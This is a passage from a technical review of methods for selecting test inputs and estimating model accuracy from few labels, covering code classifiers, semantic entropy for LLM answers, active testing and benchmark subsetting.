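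More than 150 errors in 200 labels is well above one half, the highest error rate expected among inputs chosen by an uncertainty metric on a calibrated two-class model. DSA also exceeded that limit on film reviews in Zhang and colleagues' results, which seemed too good to be true. Asgari and colleagues explicitly define DSA by the predicted class, so their result makes it somewhat more plausible that DSA can find errors this well without the true labels. However, the high count may come from a detector with a systematic fault, since two of the three detectors are right only 66% and 75% of the time.

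Entropy probably did poorly on technical debt because seven of the nine models there are multi-label classifiers, whose probabilities don't have to add up to 1. A label with a probability of 0.05 adds 0.15 to the entropy, while one with a probability of 0.95 adds only 0.05, although the model is equally confident in both cases.

I would trust the comparisons between scores more than those between strategies. If a strategy includes input $i$ in the sample with probability $\pi_i$, the expected number of errors is

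$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Two of the strategies, pivotal sampling and systematic sampling, should by their descriptions give each input practically the same $\pi_i$. They should therefore find about equally many errors, but with DSA on clones they found 22 and 58. At least one of the two programs probably doesn't match its description.

### Accuracy estimates for the code models

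The next table gives the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, of the accuracy estimates from 200 labels. Ranges cover all seven scores.

| Method | Clones | Vulnerabilities | Technical debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| K-center stratified sampling | 1.9–2.3 | 2.8–3.3 | 2.1–3.0 |
| Stratified sampling by DSA | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Stratified sampling by maximum probability | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
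| DeepEST | 4.9–5.9 | 8.4–9.6 | 4.9–8.8 |

K-center stratified sampling, which nobody had used for test selection, spreads its groups over the whole range of scores. It chooses the group centres by repeatedly picking the input whose score is furthest from those already picked. It then assigns every other input to the nearest centre and samples at random within each group. It was more precise than random selection for all 21 combinations of score and task. Matching its best result, 2.1 points on technical debt, would take about 370 labels with random selection. On vulnerabilities, the gain was never more than 0.6 points.

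The ordinary stratified method did well with DSA scores, but with maximum probability it did worse than random selection. One likely reason is that Neyman allocation has to assign labels based on how much the scores vary within a group, rather than how much the errors vary. An overconfident model gives a large group of inputs probabilities close to 1. Their scores hardly vary, so the group gets few labels even if it contains many errors, and each of those labels represents a large part of the pool.

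### Which earlier findings held

The broad pattern from image classifiers held for code models. Uncertainty metrics found more errors than random selection, DeepEST found many errors but estimated accuracy poorly, and no combination of score and strategy was best for both purposes.

Several details changed between images and code. In the DeepSample experiments on images, random selection was among the three most precise methods in half the comparisons, but on code it was not in the top statistical group. DSA was the best score for estimating accuracy on images, but on code LSA and MDSA were more consistent across budgets. Unequal probability sampling found nearly five times as many errors as random selection on MNIST. It found at most 18% more on any code task, partly because random selection already found so many there.

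These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that random selection gave the best accuracy estimates, because their comparison didn't include the two methods that were most precise on code, k-center stratified sampling and the similar D²Strat.

Asgari and colleagues didn't test distribution shift. They used each benchmark's own test set as a stand-in for the data a model receives in use, and they warn that real data may follow a different distribution. They also left out MetaSel, although it was designed for fine-tuned models like these.

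Running the model takes most of the computing time. For 1,000 inputs, the median time was 142 seconds to run the model and extract its activations, 3 seconds to compute the surprise scores, and less than a hundredth of a second to compute the uncertainty scores. DSA's extra computing time, noticeable on small networks, therefore matters much less here. But every score requires running the model on the whole pool, whereas random selection requires running it only on the inputs that people will label.

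### Why generated text is harder

Asgari and colleagues excluded models that write code because neither the scores nor the definition of an error carries over directly. A classifier's answer is right if it matches the label, but a program or a summary can be right in many forms. Someone therefore has to judge each answer, and judges make mistakes and disagree.

A language model's probabilities are also harder to interpret. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The probability can be split between different phrasings of the same answer as well as between different answers. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. It writes "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "The capital is Canberra" three times. The entropy over these three strings is 1.09. If it wrote "Canberra" five times and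 "Sydney" five times, the entropy would be only 0.69, although the model would be wrong half the time.

Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. The first set of answers now scores 0, and the second still scores 0.69. Semantic entropy still misses confident errors, because a model that answers "Sydney" all ten times also scores 0.

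### Fewer labels for written answers

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use semantic entropy to estimate accuracy from fewer labels:

1. A smaller model, the surrogate, answers every question in the pool ten times.
2. Questions with a semantic entropy of 0 form one group. The others form four groups of equal size, from low to high entropy.
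3. Each group $h$ gets a number of labels proportional to $N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right)$, where $N_h$ is its size and $p_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one.
4. The tested model answers questions drawn at random from each group, and the estimate weights each group's result by its size.

The formula in step 3 limits the harm that the surrogate's confident errors can do. Its square root can't exceed 0.5, so no group gets more than about 1.7 times (1.25/0.75) as many labels per question as another.

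Over 3,000 simulated trials per setting, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels. A 28% reduction makes a typical error about 15% smaller. The table shows how many labels random selection and the method needed to reach the same precision.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and tested model | Random selection | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, academic subjects | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 |
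| MMLU-Pro, harder reasoning questions | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 |
| MMBench, questions about images | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 |

The average saving is 22.9%. For MMLU-Pro, saving 74 labels takes about 120,000 answers from the surrogate, because the pool has 12,032 questions. That is worthwhile if experts have to check the answers, but probably not if labelling is cheap. In every benchmark, the models wrote free text from which a program could extract a definite final answer. Liu and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work because errors in judging the answers could hide errors in the estimate.

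The new method drops LURE, the weighted estimator from active testing. Liu and colleagues first tried LURE with token-level entropy and then with semantic entropy, but neither version beat random selection on any of the four benchmarks. They attribute this to the very large weights that LURE gives to questions that are easy for the surrogate but hard for the tested model.

LURE worked well for language models used as classifiers. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* used a 7-billion-parameter surrogate, with a few labelled examples in its prompt, to select inputs for testing a model ten times its size. The surrogate needed no retraining, and the tester didn't have to run the larger model on the whole pool. Across four datasets and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error was 32%.

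That study measured logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct class, so its gains may not carry over to accuracy. In one setting, active testing did badly on a sentiment dataset, and the paper traces this to wrong labels. When both models confidently give the right answer, a wrong label makes that answer look like a confident error, which distorts the weighted estimate.

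### Small subsets of a benchmark

Even when a benchmark already has answers, developers may want to test each new model on only part of it to save computing time. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing such a subset on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, with subsets of 2% to 50% of the questions, estimates of a model's score from randomly chosen questions were off by 3.47 points on average. TinyBenchmarks and ZipBench, which are more elaborate methods, were off by 3.65 and 3.23 points.

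Random subsets usually work well but are occasionally far off, and then they tend to misjudge many models in the same direction. Language models often fail on the same questions, so a subset that happens to be too easy flatters them all. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two models' results, the average error over $M$ models has a standard deviation of

$$s = c(k)\,\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}},$$

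where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one model's results over the questions and $c(k)$ is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ for a small subset of $k$ questions. With $k = 100$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, $s$ is 5 points for one model and 3.0 for ten, and it never falls below 2.7 however many models the developers test. An error that all models share does not change their order, so it matters less for a leaderboard than for deciding whether one model is good enough.

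Ling and colleagues' own method, BestRand, draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average on a larger pool. This reduced the average error on text to 2.92 points. BestRand needs the answer to every question in the larger pool to score the cheap models, so it can't replace test selection when the pool is unlabelled. It also reduced errors by an average of 21.8% under shifts in score range, model family and time. These shifts change which models are evaluated, so the result doesn't show how well a subset works when the questions change.
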